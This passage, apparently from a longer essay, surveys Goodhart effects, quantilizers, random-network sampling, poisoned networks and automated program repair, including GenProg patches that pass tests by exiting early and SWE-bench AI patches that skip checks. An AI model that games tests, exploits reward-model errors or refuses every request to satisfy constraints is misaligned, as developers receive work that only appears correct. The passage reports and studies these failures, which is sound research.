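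This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the expected true value can then fall back to its average under the base distribution as the mark rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

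This happens because some ways of reaching a high score are much more likely than others. If the value $V$ and the error $X$ are both standard normal, they are about ten billion times more likely to both exceed 5 than $X$ alone is to exceed 10. Suppose the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls roughly as $1/x^3$. An error above 10 is then nearly half a million times more likely than a value and an error both above 5, so almost every policy that scores above 10 does so because its error is large.

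For a standard normal $V$ and any independent error with a density, integration by parts gives an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \frac{f_U(t)}{P(U \ge t)},$$

where $f_U$ is the probability density of the score. The right-hand side is the proportional rate at which the pass rate falls as the mark rises. If raising the mark by 0.01 removes 2 per cent of the passing policies, their average true value is about 2. The table compares the t-distributed error with a normal error of the same standard deviation, 1.73:

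| Policies that pass | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| 1 in a million | 2.47 | 0.03 |

When the passing mark is loose, the heavy-tailed error is slightly better than the other because most of the errors are small. But when only one policy in a thousand passes, the passing policies score about 15.6 on average, of which only 0.29 is true value.

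The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers many other distributions. It requires $V$ and $X$ to be independent and $V$ to have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost always just one of them is responsible. Finally, the tail of $V$ must be lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Formally, for some $p > 1$,

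$$\frac{t^p\,P(V > t)}{P(X > t)} \to 0.$$

Under these conditions $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[V]$ as $t$ grows.

The proof starts from the fact that, among policies above the mark, the density of $V$ is proportional to $f_V(v)\,P(X \ge t - v)$. It then divides the possible values of $V$ into four regions, using a distance $h$ that grows slowly with $t$:

- Between $-h$ and $h$, the error's tail is so flat that $P(X \ge t - v)$ hardly depends on $v$. The distribution of $V$ keeps its shape here, and almost all the probability is in this region.
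- Below $-h$, $V$ is unusually low and the error has to be even larger to compensate, so the region contributes almost nothing.
- Between $h$ and $t - h$, value and error are both fairly large, which is much rarer than one extreme error.
- Above $t - h$, $V$ almost reaches the mark by itself. These values are at least about as large as $t$, so even a small share of them could raise the average, and the condition on the two tails prevents this.

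In the opposite direction, Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true value grows without limit if $V$ has no upper bound and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. Neither theorem covers errors with exponential tails. For example, if the error's tail falls as $e^{-2x}$ and $V$ is standard normal, the average true value levels off at 2.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues had a chat model generate 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer). The scores looked approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove it. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring texts, and the best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chat model would produce that text with a probability of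 about $10^{-582}$, so no feasible number of random draws would return it.

### When the error depends on the policy

Kwa and colleagues think real scores probably violate the independence assumption, because earlier experiments by other researchers found that strong optimisation against small reward models lowers true performance. That shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value.

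*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that when errors are independent of true value, the policies that score above a mark are on average no worse than the base distribution. Without independence they can be much worse, even if the score is right on average for every kind of policy. Suppose 999 policies in 1,000 have a true value near zero and errors of at most 1. The remaining one is a disaster with a true value of −100, and evaluators are equally likely to score such a policy 200 too high or 200 too low. Only disasters can then pass a mark of 50. One base policy in 2,000 passes, which is too few for the quantilizer bound to give any protection. If the mark were low enough for a tenth of policies to pass, at most one in a hundred of those would be a disaster.

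Light tails don't help if mediocre policies have the largest errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is standard normal, the error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. Nearly all high scores then come from policies in the middle range, so the average true value above a high mark can't get much beyond 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, since within that range the better policies need less luck to pass.)

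A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier article on the same model, thought the independence assumption was implausible for a related reason. A score often works well in the ordinary situations people designed it for but fails elsewhere. For example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

True value can therefore change with the mark in several ways. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns for best-of-N and similar methods: true value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the third pattern, the peak is the best setting, but the score alone doesn't show where it is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the peak in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers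 need a limit on optimisation that doesn't depend on finding it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raised the same difficulty for quantilizers, where lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

### Objections to quantilizers

The guarantee depends entirely on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* objects that it is unclear where a trustworthy one would come from. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. But a developer has to estimate those probabilities, which is hardest for rare harmful actions. If one human action in 10,000 is harmful rather than one in a million, the limit on a 0.001-quantilizer's chance of taking a harmful action rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. A uniform distribution doesn't require these estimates, but it has no connection to what people normally do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To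 Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, along with other decision rules.

MIRI acknowledges a second problem, which arises when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects that the score leaves out. Suppose half of all human actions do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm, so the average is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer might select only the harmful half. Carey proves that if these unscored effects have no limit in either direction, quantilizing lacks the guarantee that imitating people has.

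Repeated use can also defeat the guarantee. Suppose a disaster happens only if a system makes 20 particular choices in a row, each with probability 1/2 under the base distribution. Random behaviour causes it about once in a million attempts. A 0.5-quantilizer applied to each choice separately could cause it every time, if the dangerous option always scores higher. Applying the quantilizer once, to the whole sequence, at most doubles the risk, but it makes the system much less useful. If a policy consists of 1,000 independent decisions that contribute equally to a normally distributed score, a 0.001-quantilizer over whole policies improves each decision by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 if every decision is quantilized separately. Separate draws are safe enough if the harms of different decisions simply add up, because the expected total then grows by a factor of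 at most $1/q$. They aren't safe in the 20-step example, because the harm there depends on the whole sequence of choices.

Even for a single decision, a safe $q$ may not achieve much. If people succeed at a task once in a trillion attempts, a cutoff that only successes pass has a $q$ of at most one in a trillion, and the guarantee is worthless unless harm is much rarer. Each further improvement also requires a larger increase in the limit on harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that if true value is normally distributed, the best of $N$ draws is on average about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean when $N$ is large. Even with a perfect score, going from 1,000 draws to a million raises this average only from 3.2 to 4.9, while the limit on harm rises a thousandfold. One response is to improve the base distribution so that success is common enough for a moderate $q$.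 Taylor suggested another, which is to guarantee low impact only within a restricted domain and let the system have large effects elsewhere.

A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximiser. MIRI answers that people rarely do this, so a base distribution of human actions gives it a low probability, which the quantilizer can multiply by at most $1/q$. *Embedded Agency* still says a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

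One participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem. A developer can use guess-and-check for short answers, but that is much harder for policies that act over months.

Carey approximated quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward and stay upright. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than agents trained to maximise the score. They beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, where the strictest quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, did substantially better. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

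Recent research has focused on best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the method can be optimal with the right $N$ if the base model is likely enough to produce good answers, but that a large $N$ leads it to exploit errors in the score. The paper proposes an alternative that also samples and rejects answers but treats uncertain scores pessimistically. It proves that this method's performance doesn't decline as $N$ grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that pessimistic selection can beat best-of-N in a model with normal distributions. Both methods do more than apply a pass mark, because they use information about where the score is unreliable.

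## Experiments with randomly drawn neural networks

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. For neural networks, one obvious base distribution is random weights. Researchers draw weights at random, keep the networks that fit some training data, and test these on new inputs. The training examples act as the specification, and the correct labels for new inputs stand in for what the designers intended. These experiments measure typical solutions directly rather than by analogy with random formulas. But the networks are tiny by current standards, and the specifications are small sets of labelled pictures.

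Most of this work concerns the volume hypothesis, which is that weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data. A network generalises well if it gives the right answers on new inputs. "Volume" here means probability under the base distribution, which might draw each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Some researchers use the same name for the claim that training by gradient descent reaches different kinds of solution roughly in proportion to their volume. Since trained networks usually generalise, this second claim would more or less imply the first, but the first could be true without it.

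Networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings of the weights fit every training example and still fail on new inputs. Researchers have long asked why training avoids these settings, and one common explanation is that gradient descent is biased toward solutions that work on new inputs. If the volume hypothesis is right, almost any method that fits the data would avoid them.

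### Guess-and-check with handwritten digits

The most direct test applies guess-and-check to the weights. A researcher draws weights at random and keeps the networks that fit a small training set until there are, say, 100. Their average accuracy on new inputs estimates the accuracy of a typical solution. The researcher then trains the same number of networks by gradient descent on the same examples and compares the two averages.

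The number of draws needed to find a passing network grows quickly with the number of examples. With $n$ examples from two classes, a table of random answers passes with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in four billion for 32 examples. With 30 examples from ten classes, the probability is one in $10^{30}$. Random networks can pass more often than random tables, but the published experiments still stop at about 32 examples.

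The dispute began in 2022 with *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues. They reported that guess-and-check achieved accuracy comparable to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and training sets of 2 to 32 pictures. They also showed that the same network can fit its training set perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test pictures, so the good results were not inevitable.

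However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, the loss being the quantity that training reduces. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten makes one of these networks more confident without changing any of its answers, which lowers the loss once every training answer is right. They therefore rescaled the weights before calculating the loss, and grouped the networks by the result. Their slides acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have a higher loss than trained ones. The comparison therefore mostly leaves out the high-loss networks, which are the typical solutions.

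Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). In one test, they used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fit the same 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average accuracy on new pictures was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. When they used the standard way of choosing starting weights, which adjusts their scale to the size of each layer, accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent for SGD and stayed about the same for guess-and-check.

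The original starting weights were so large that they effectively stopped the training early. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as a network gets all 16 pictures right, its loss is almost zero and gradient descent has little left to correct. Guess-and-check doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. A typical solution in this test is therefore wrong about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for a properly trained network.

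Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit every example. In almost all cases, further training improved their accuracy on new pictures, and they ended up much like ordinary trained networks. They already met the specification "get these 16 pictures right", but training kept reducing the loss, which moved the boundary between the two classes further from the examples. Gradient descent thus optimises for more than the pass-or-fail condition, and here that led it to a rare kind of solution, just as fast algorithms find rare solutions in the perceptron.

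Even SGD doesn't find the best solutions in the set. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network was considerably more accurate when trained on 400 pictures than on a few dozen. The better weights also fit the smaller training sets, but SGD doesn't find them without the extra data.

### Estimating volumes with a random walk

With larger training sets, weight settings that give perfect training accuracy are far too rare to find by chance, so researchers borrowed the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It estimates $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings that give training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. At $A = 100$ per cent, the value of $Q$ at which $g$ is largest is the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data.

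Suppose a million settings have low accuracy, 1,000 have medium accuracy and one has high accuracy. An ordinary random walk would almost never reach the last one. But if one knew these counts, one could accept each proposed move with probability $\min(1, g/g')$, where $g$ is the count for the current group and $g'$ the count for the proposed one. The walk would then always accept a move to a rarer group, but would leave the single high-accuracy setting for a medium one in only one out of 1,000 attempts. In the long run it would spend equal time in all three groups. The algorithm adjusts its estimates of the counts until the walk behaves this way:

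1. Set every estimate $g(A,Q)$ to 1 and every visit count to zero.
2. Change a few random weights and measure the training and test accuracy of the resulting network.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min(1, g/g')$, using the current estimates.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor $f$, initially 2.718, which discourages the walk from returning there, and add one to that pair's visit count.
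5. Once all pairs have had roughly the same number of visits, reset the visit counts, replace $f$ with its square root and continue. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

This gives only relative counts, which are enough to find the peak. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied the method to a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. The most common networks with no training errors had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

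Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks. Their networks had continuous weights, so they used a version of the algorithm that moves the weights like particles in a physics simulation. In one test, a network with 362 weights learned from 250 pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Typical networks that fit these pictures classified about 76 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 68 per cent for networks trained with SGD. This advantage faded as networks got wider. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, from the same group, reports a larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. There, gradient descent can get stuck among poor, atypical solutions.

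Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. In June 2026 they published Wang–Landau estimates for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 pictures, divided equally among ten classes. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Every weight was either $+1$ or $-1$, and their base model had 75,958 weights. This table gives its accuracy on new pictures:

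| Pictures | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The "gradient descent" column shows results for training that uses all the examples at every step. A table of answers drawn uniformly at random from those that fit the examples would be right on 10 per cent of new pictures, however many examples there were. With three examples per class, typical networks that fit the examples are right nearly three times as often as that, but only about half as often as trained networks.

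Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper model and a wider one, for a total of 12 comparisons between typical and trained networks. The accuracy gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in all 12, although it grew slightly between 300 and 600 in 4 of them. They conclude that typical solutions catch up with trained ones as data accumulate. The peaks also became sharper with more data, so typical networks differed less from each other in accuracy.

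How far typical base models catch up with networks trained by gradient descent depends on how one measures the gap. With 30 MNIST examples, a typical base model makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as a trained network, but with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. Both kinds of network improve, and the gap in percentage points shrinks partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio of mistakes falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

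The amount of data can't fully explain the dispute either. Yang and colleagues found typical networks about 8 points ahead of SGD with 250 MNIST pictures, while Pakman and colleagues found them 12 points behind with 300. The first network had 362 continuous weights and the second about 76,000 binary ones. Network size could plausibly explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues saw the advantage of typical networks fade as the networks got wider. But the type of weight differs too, and these experiments can't separate the two.

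Binary weights also complicate the comparison with training. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, which a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ doesn't allow, so Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with a method that adjusts a continuous copy of each weight and uses only the copy's sign in the network. Results for ordinary networks could be different. The largest training set was a hundredth of the full MNIST, and even then the longest calculation took 645 hours. It is unknown whether the gap would close, level off or widen with far more data. Pakman and colleagues say they weren't trying to model large-scale training.

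### The space around a trained network

Sampling whole networks is impossible at the scale of a language model, but one can start from a trained model and estimate how much of the surrounding weight space gives nearly the same behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, pick many random directions in weight space and move along each until the network's outputs differ from the original outputs by more than a small set amount. If $r$ is the distance moved in a given direction and the network has $N$ weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over directions. They then weight the region by the distribution of starting weights used for training, which turns the volume into a probability.

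For Pythia 31M, a small language model with roughly 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of drawing a network with nearly the same behaviour is about one in

$$10^{3.6 \times 10^8},$$

a number with 360 million zeros, or about 12 zeros for every weight in the model.

The true probability is almost certainly higher. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that extends 1 per cent further than another contributes about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much to the average, because the length is raised to the power of the number of weights. A few very long directions therefore account for almost all of the volume, and a random sample is likely to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often in directions where the network seems insensitive to change, but they don't know how close it is to the true value. They also count only networks they can reach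 in a straight line from the trained one, which leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere, such as those with the same hidden units in a different order.

The figure shows that guess-and-check is hopeless for language models, but it doesn't show that the trained model is an unusual solution. In the earlier example with 1,000 yes-or-no situations, every policy had probability $2^{-1000}$, including the typical ones. Judging whether a solution is typical requires comparing it with others that meet the same specification.

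One such comparison uses "poisoned" networks. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained networks to fit their ordinary training data while getting a separate set of examples wrong. The resulting networks got all the ordinary training data right but did badly on new inputs. They satisfy the specification, but they were deliberately steered away from the intended solution. Huang and colleagues found that these networks occupy much smaller regions of weight space than normally trained ones, which would explain why ordinary training doesn't produce them.

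Scherlis and Belrose found the same in a picture classifier with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had the larger region for much of training, but its region became the smaller one after about 30,000 steps. Around the same time, its performance on new pictures fell well behind the other network's. The difference in region size appeared even when they estimated it using only ordinary training pictures, on which the two networks behave alike. They hope such estimates could eventually help detect hidden unwanted behaviour in AI models.

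In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), adding wrongly labelled pictures equal to about 3 per cent of the training set was enough to make the region around the trained network noticeably smaller, with a few exceptions. Fan and colleagues also report a result less favourable to the volume hypothesis. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST pictures also fits any 600 of them, so it belongs to the solution set for those 600. It generalises far better than a network trained on the 600 alone, but the region around it is much smaller. So when there are few conditions, excellent solutions exist but take up little space. As Fan and colleagues added data, nearly all regions shrank, and those around poor solutions shrank faster. In two other tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, they instead found that training sometimes ended in a smaller region than the one around a network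 trained on more data.

All these studies compare individual regions, but the volume hypothesis is about the total volume of each kind of solution. As with clusters in random formulas, that total depends on the number of regions as well as their size, as Fan and colleagues also note. If the regions of poor solutions were $10^{100}$ times smaller than those of good solutions but $10^{1000}$ times as numerous, almost every network that fits the data would still be poor. The poisoning experiments are therefore consistent with the hypothesis but are weaker evidence for it than the sampling experiments.

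### Simplicity bias

Typical fitting networks do much better than random tables because of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, which Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in a small network. A single artificial neuron is small enough to work the bias out exactly. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. Draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ uniformly between −1 and 1. The four possible inputs allow 16 functions, and integrating over the weights gives these probabilities:

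| Function | Random weights | Random table |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 13/48 | 3/48 |
| Always yes | 13/48 | 3/48 |
| Yes if $x_1 = 1$ | 2/48 | 3/48 |
| Yes if both inputs are 1 | 1/48 | 3/48 |
| Yes if exactly one input is 1 | 0 | 3/48 |

The two constant functions account for more than half of the weight settings but only an eighth of the tables. Only two functions meet a specification that requires "no" whenever at least one input is 0: "always no" and "yes if both inputs are 1". Guess-and-check over tables chooses between them with equal probability, but guess-and-check over weights returns "always no" 13 times out of 14. This bias helps a lot if the designers wanted "always no", but if they wanted "yes" when both inputs are 1, it usually gives them a neuron that gets that case wrong.

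In larger networks the bias comes from redundancy. Suppose a network computes some function whenever 100 of its binary weights have particular values, whatever the other weights are. The function then has a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, whether the network has 1,000 weights or a million. A more complicated function requires more weights to have particular values, and each additional one halves the probability. Consistent with this, Peleg and Hein found that the share of random networks that fit a given training set stayed the same when they made the networks wider. Deeper networks produced more complex functions, fitted the data less often, and generalised worse when they did fit.

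The share of random networks that pass also measures how well they generalise. Among networks that fit 16 examples, the fraction that also get a 17th right is, on average, their accuracy on new inputs. If that accuracy is 82.8 per cent, a 17th example eliminates only about 17 per cent of the remaining networks, whereas it would eliminate half of the remaining tables. For very small training sets, the bias can make a random network less likely to pass than a random table. If the specification for the neuron is "no" when both inputs are 0 and "yes" when both are 1, a random neuron passes with probability 7/48, compared with 12/48 for a random table, because the constant functions always fail.

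Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is the more basic explanation and that the volume hypothesis follows from it. The training data alone don't determine which solutions generalise well, because that also depends on the correct answers to new inputs. If those answers came from coin tosses, no typical network could predict them. Large volume goes with good generalisation only when random weights produce the intended function relatively often. Some critics of arguments that count possible AI goals similarly object that counting functions ignores how much more probable some functions are than others.

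### A bound for random fitting networks

Simplicity bias leads to a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of weights. Pakman and colleagues credit versions of the argument to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues. Suppose the intended function has probability $p$ under the base distribution. Someone draws $n$ inputs independently from some distribution, labels them with the intended answers, and then draws a network at random from those that fit all $n$ examples. The guarantee limits the probability that the network's error, the share of new inputs it gets wrong, is above $e$.

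A particular function with an error above $e$ gets each example right with probability below $1-e$, so it fits all $n$ with probability at most $(1-e)^n$. Adding up over all such functions, weighted by their base probabilities, gives at most $(1-e)^n$ for the expected probability of the bad functions that survive. The intended function always survives, so the total probability of the survivors is at least $p$. Dividing one by the other gives

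$$P(\text{error} > e) \;\le\; \frac{(1-e)^n}{p}.$$

To keep this risk below $\delta$, one needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-e)}$$

examples. For $p = 2^{-100}$, an error level of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, the answer is 1,442. A common simplification replaces $-\ln(1-e)$ with the slightly smaller $e$, which gives about 1,480.

This is a theorem that holds for any base distribution, so it would apply to AI policies as well as picture classifiers. Each halving of $p$ requires between 13 and 14 more examples at the same error level, so an intended function with probability $2^{-1000}$ would need about 13,600. The bound helps only when the base distribution favours the intended function. A uniform draw over answers in 1,000 situations also gives $p = 2^{-1000}$, but the bound is useless there because 13,600 random examples would already cover practically every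 situation.

The bound is also conservative. In the binary perceptron with a teacher, $p$ is $2^{-N}$ for $N$ weights, and the bound requires 2.4 examples per weight to keep the error below 25 per cent. According to the more exact theory, the error is zero from about 1.25 examples per weight.

For AI policies, $p$ is the hardest quantity to obtain. Nobody knows how likely random weights are to produce the policy a developer has in mind, and if the network can't represent that policy exactly, $p$ is zero and the bound is uninformative. The theorem also concerns random draws, while developers train their models. It would extend to training, with at most a tenfold increase in risk, if one could show that gradient descent never makes any set of fitting networks more than, say, ten times as likely as guess-and-check does. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples real networks exactly in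 proportion to volume, but they endorse a looser version of the idea, which compares whole regions of low loss.

The error level $e$ measures how often a network is wrong, regardless of how serious the mistakes are. If one input in 1,000 describes a medical emergency, a network that mishandles every emergency and nothing else has an error of 0.1 per cent, far below the permitted 5 per cent. Using the bound to rule out such a network, with the same $p$ and the same risk, would take about 74,000 examples.

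Most importantly, the guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the examples. If some inputs occur up to $r$ times as often in use as they did in testing, the system's error can be up to $r$ times as high, so a limit of 5 per cent becomes 50 per cent when $r$ is 10. The guarantee sets no limit on the error for kinds of input that never appear in testing.

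## Counts of programs that pass a test suite

A computer can list thousands of small changes to a program and test each one, which nobody can do for all the networks that fit a training set. Many automated program repair systems start with a program that fails at least one of its tests and search in this way for a patch, a change to the code, that makes every test pass. Researchers call such a patch plausible, and correct only if it also removes the bug without causing new ones. The tests are thus a specification, the plausible patches are its solution set, and the correct patches are the solutions that do what the developers intended. The counts in this section were measured on real software, but applying them to AI policies is again an analogy.

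### Listing the candidates

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, made the first systematic count of plausible and correct patches. They applied two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, to 69 bugs from eight large open-source programs. Both systems first rank the program's statements by how likely each is to be involved in the bug. A statement may rank higher, for instance, if failing tests run it and passing tests don't. The systems then apply a fixed set of changes to the top-ranked statements, such as adding a condition to an "if", skipping a statement unless some condition holds, or swapping one variable for another that appears nearby. The resulting patches make up the search space. By varying the number of statements and the set of changes, Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces for each bug, or 1,104 in total.

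For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. For most of the other 24 bugs no space contained more than one, and the maximum was four. Long and Rinard then ran both systems on these 24 bugs for up to 12 hours per search space and inspected every plausible patch. The totals for SPR, with the 200 top-ranked statements, were:

| Program | Menu of changes | Plausible patches | Correct ones | Plausible per correct |
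|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except PHP (11 bugs) | Standard | 2,558 | 8 | 320 |
| All except PHP (11 bugs) | More conditions | 10,823 | 6 | 1,804 |
| PHP (13 bugs) | Standard | 197 | 15 | 13 |
| PHP (13 bugs) | More conditions | 330 | 13 | 25 |

About one in 320 of the patches in the first row is correct. The PHP interpreter comes with 8,471 tests, while the other programs have between 12 and 773. Long and Rinard attribute PHP's much better ratio to these extra tests, which for three PHP bugs eliminated every wrong patch that the systems tried. PHP may differ from the other programs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stronger tests.

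Allowing more types of condition in patches adds plausible patches far more often than correct ones. Suppose that $x$ is 10 and $y$ is 3 whenever the tests reach some statement. The conditions `x == 10`, `y == 3` and `x > y` are then all true in every test, so if one of them yields a plausible patch, all three do. But they behave differently on other values, and at most one of them is likely to be what the program needs.

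Larger search spaces often led Prophet to fewer correct repairs. With 200 statements and the standard menu, the space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them the first patch that passed the tests was correct. With 2,000 statements and the longest menu, the space contained a correct patch for 24 bugs, but the first patch that passed was correct for only 6. For 11 of the others, a wrong patch passed first, and for the other 7, the 12-hour limit ran out before any patch passed.

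### Patches that delete the feature

A year earlier, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) had re-examined three older repair systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. The developers of the best known, GenProg, had reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues found that 304 of GenProg's 414 published patches did not produce the right outputs in the tests. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program exited with a success code. For PHP, the patched interpreter also ran the script that tested it. The conference slides by Qi and colleagues show one patch that passed, `main(){ exit(0); }`, which exits immediately with a success code.

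The other 110 patches were plausible, but only 5 were correct. In effect, 104 of the 110 just deleted something, either by removing a statement or block of code or by making a function return or the program exit early. The same was true of 37 of 44 plausible patches from the second system and 22 of 27 from the third.

Qi (2015), in a master's thesis of the same title, describes one such patch from the original version of GenProg. It repairs `look`, a Unix command that finds the lines in a sorted file that begin with a given string. The program searches by repeatedly jumping to the middle of the remaining lines. The patch is equivalent to replacing the line that computes the middle:

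```
-  mid = (top + bot) / 2;
+  exit(0);
```

The patched program exits before searching anything. It passes because the correct output in every test happened to be empty.

Deletions pass so often because the failing test is often the only one that uses the buggy feature. A patch that removes the feature stops that test from failing and doesn't make any other test fail. One such patch removed an overflow check from an image library, reopening a security hole that could let attackers run their own code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-zero files. Similarly, a model that refuses every request meets all the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution.

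Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete code, to test deletion alone. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Deletion is occasionally the right fix, and GenProg's two correct patches were also deletions.

GenProg's output may be close to a random sample of the plausible patches it can generate. It guides its search by the number of tests a candidate passes, but most of these programs failed only one test before repair. A candidate that is nearly right then gets the same score as one that changes nothing, so the search can easily turn into guess-and-check. One of the other two systems, which searched at random, reportedly found patches faster.

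Qi and colleagues also added tests that exposed the wrong patches, then ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none, probably because GenProg could not make the changes needed to fix these bugs correctly. A stricter specification improves the typical solution only if the base distribution includes good solutions, and otherwise it leaves none.

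### Patches written by language models

A language model reads a description of the bug along with the code and writes a patch much as a programmer would, rather than trying edits from a fixed list. Researchers have mostly measured this ability with SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, and especially with SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human reviewers screened for fairness. The system being evaluated doesn't see the tests that decide whether its patch passes.

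Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 plausible patches from three such systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests, 68 of the patches failed, an average of 7.8 per cent across the three systems.

They then had a language model write new tests designed to give different results for a system's patch and the developers' patch. These tests revealed different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent). Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour. If the 77 are representative, about 11 per cent of all the plausible patches are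 definitely incorrect. If all the undecided ones were also incorrect, the figure would be about 31 per cent.

One of the incorrect patches resembles GenProg's deletions. SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates, but only when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check. The AI system's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the wrong rejections but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. This kind of shortcut was not typical. In 36 of the 77 patches, the system made the same change as the developers in a slightly different way. In 21 it changed something that they left alone, and in only 4 it left out something that they changed.

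*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found a higher rate of error. The researchers strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests and used them to re-examine patches from the 30 systems at the top of the leaderboard at the end of 2025. A language model first wrote tests for lines of code that a patch could affect but no existing test ran. A model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8 per cent), and the top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

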